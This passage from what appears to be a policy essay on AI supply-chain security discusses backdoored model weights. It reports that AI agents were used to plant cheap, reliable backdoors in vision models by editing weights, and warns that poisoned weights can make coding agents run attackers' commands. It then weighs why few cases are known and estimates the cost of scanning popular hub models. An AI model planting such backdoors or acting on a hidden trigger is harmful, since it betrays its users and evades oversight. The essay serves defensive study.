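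However, attackers no longer need much skill or money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports on researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook who asked AI agents to backdoor five vision models, including some used for content moderation. The backdoors cost less than $30 each, changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights and worked up to 100% of the time. Attackers also have more to gain. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned weights can make coding agents run an attacker's commands, so a backdoor can now lead to the same kind of theft as ordinary malware.

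The other explanation is that backdoored weights exist and nobody has looked for them. A victim would see a strange answer and probably blame an ordinary error. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the think tank IAPS, similarly says of sabotage in general that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them.

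The first explanation is more convincing for ordinary thieves, who have kept choosing methods that bring immediate gains. Many of them did not include a working model at all. That explanation is much weaker for a state or a patient spy, who might value a backdoor that stays dormant for years. The lack of known cases is poor evidence about such attackers, since the available checks would have missed their backdoors.

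A hub could narrow this uncertainty with manageable effort by scanning its most popular models first. Running the first step of Microsoft's scanner on the roughly 44,000 most downloaded repositories, many of which are not language models, would require generating about 22 million outputs. If the scanner raised a false alarm for 1% of the repositories, experts would have to examine about 440 models by hand.
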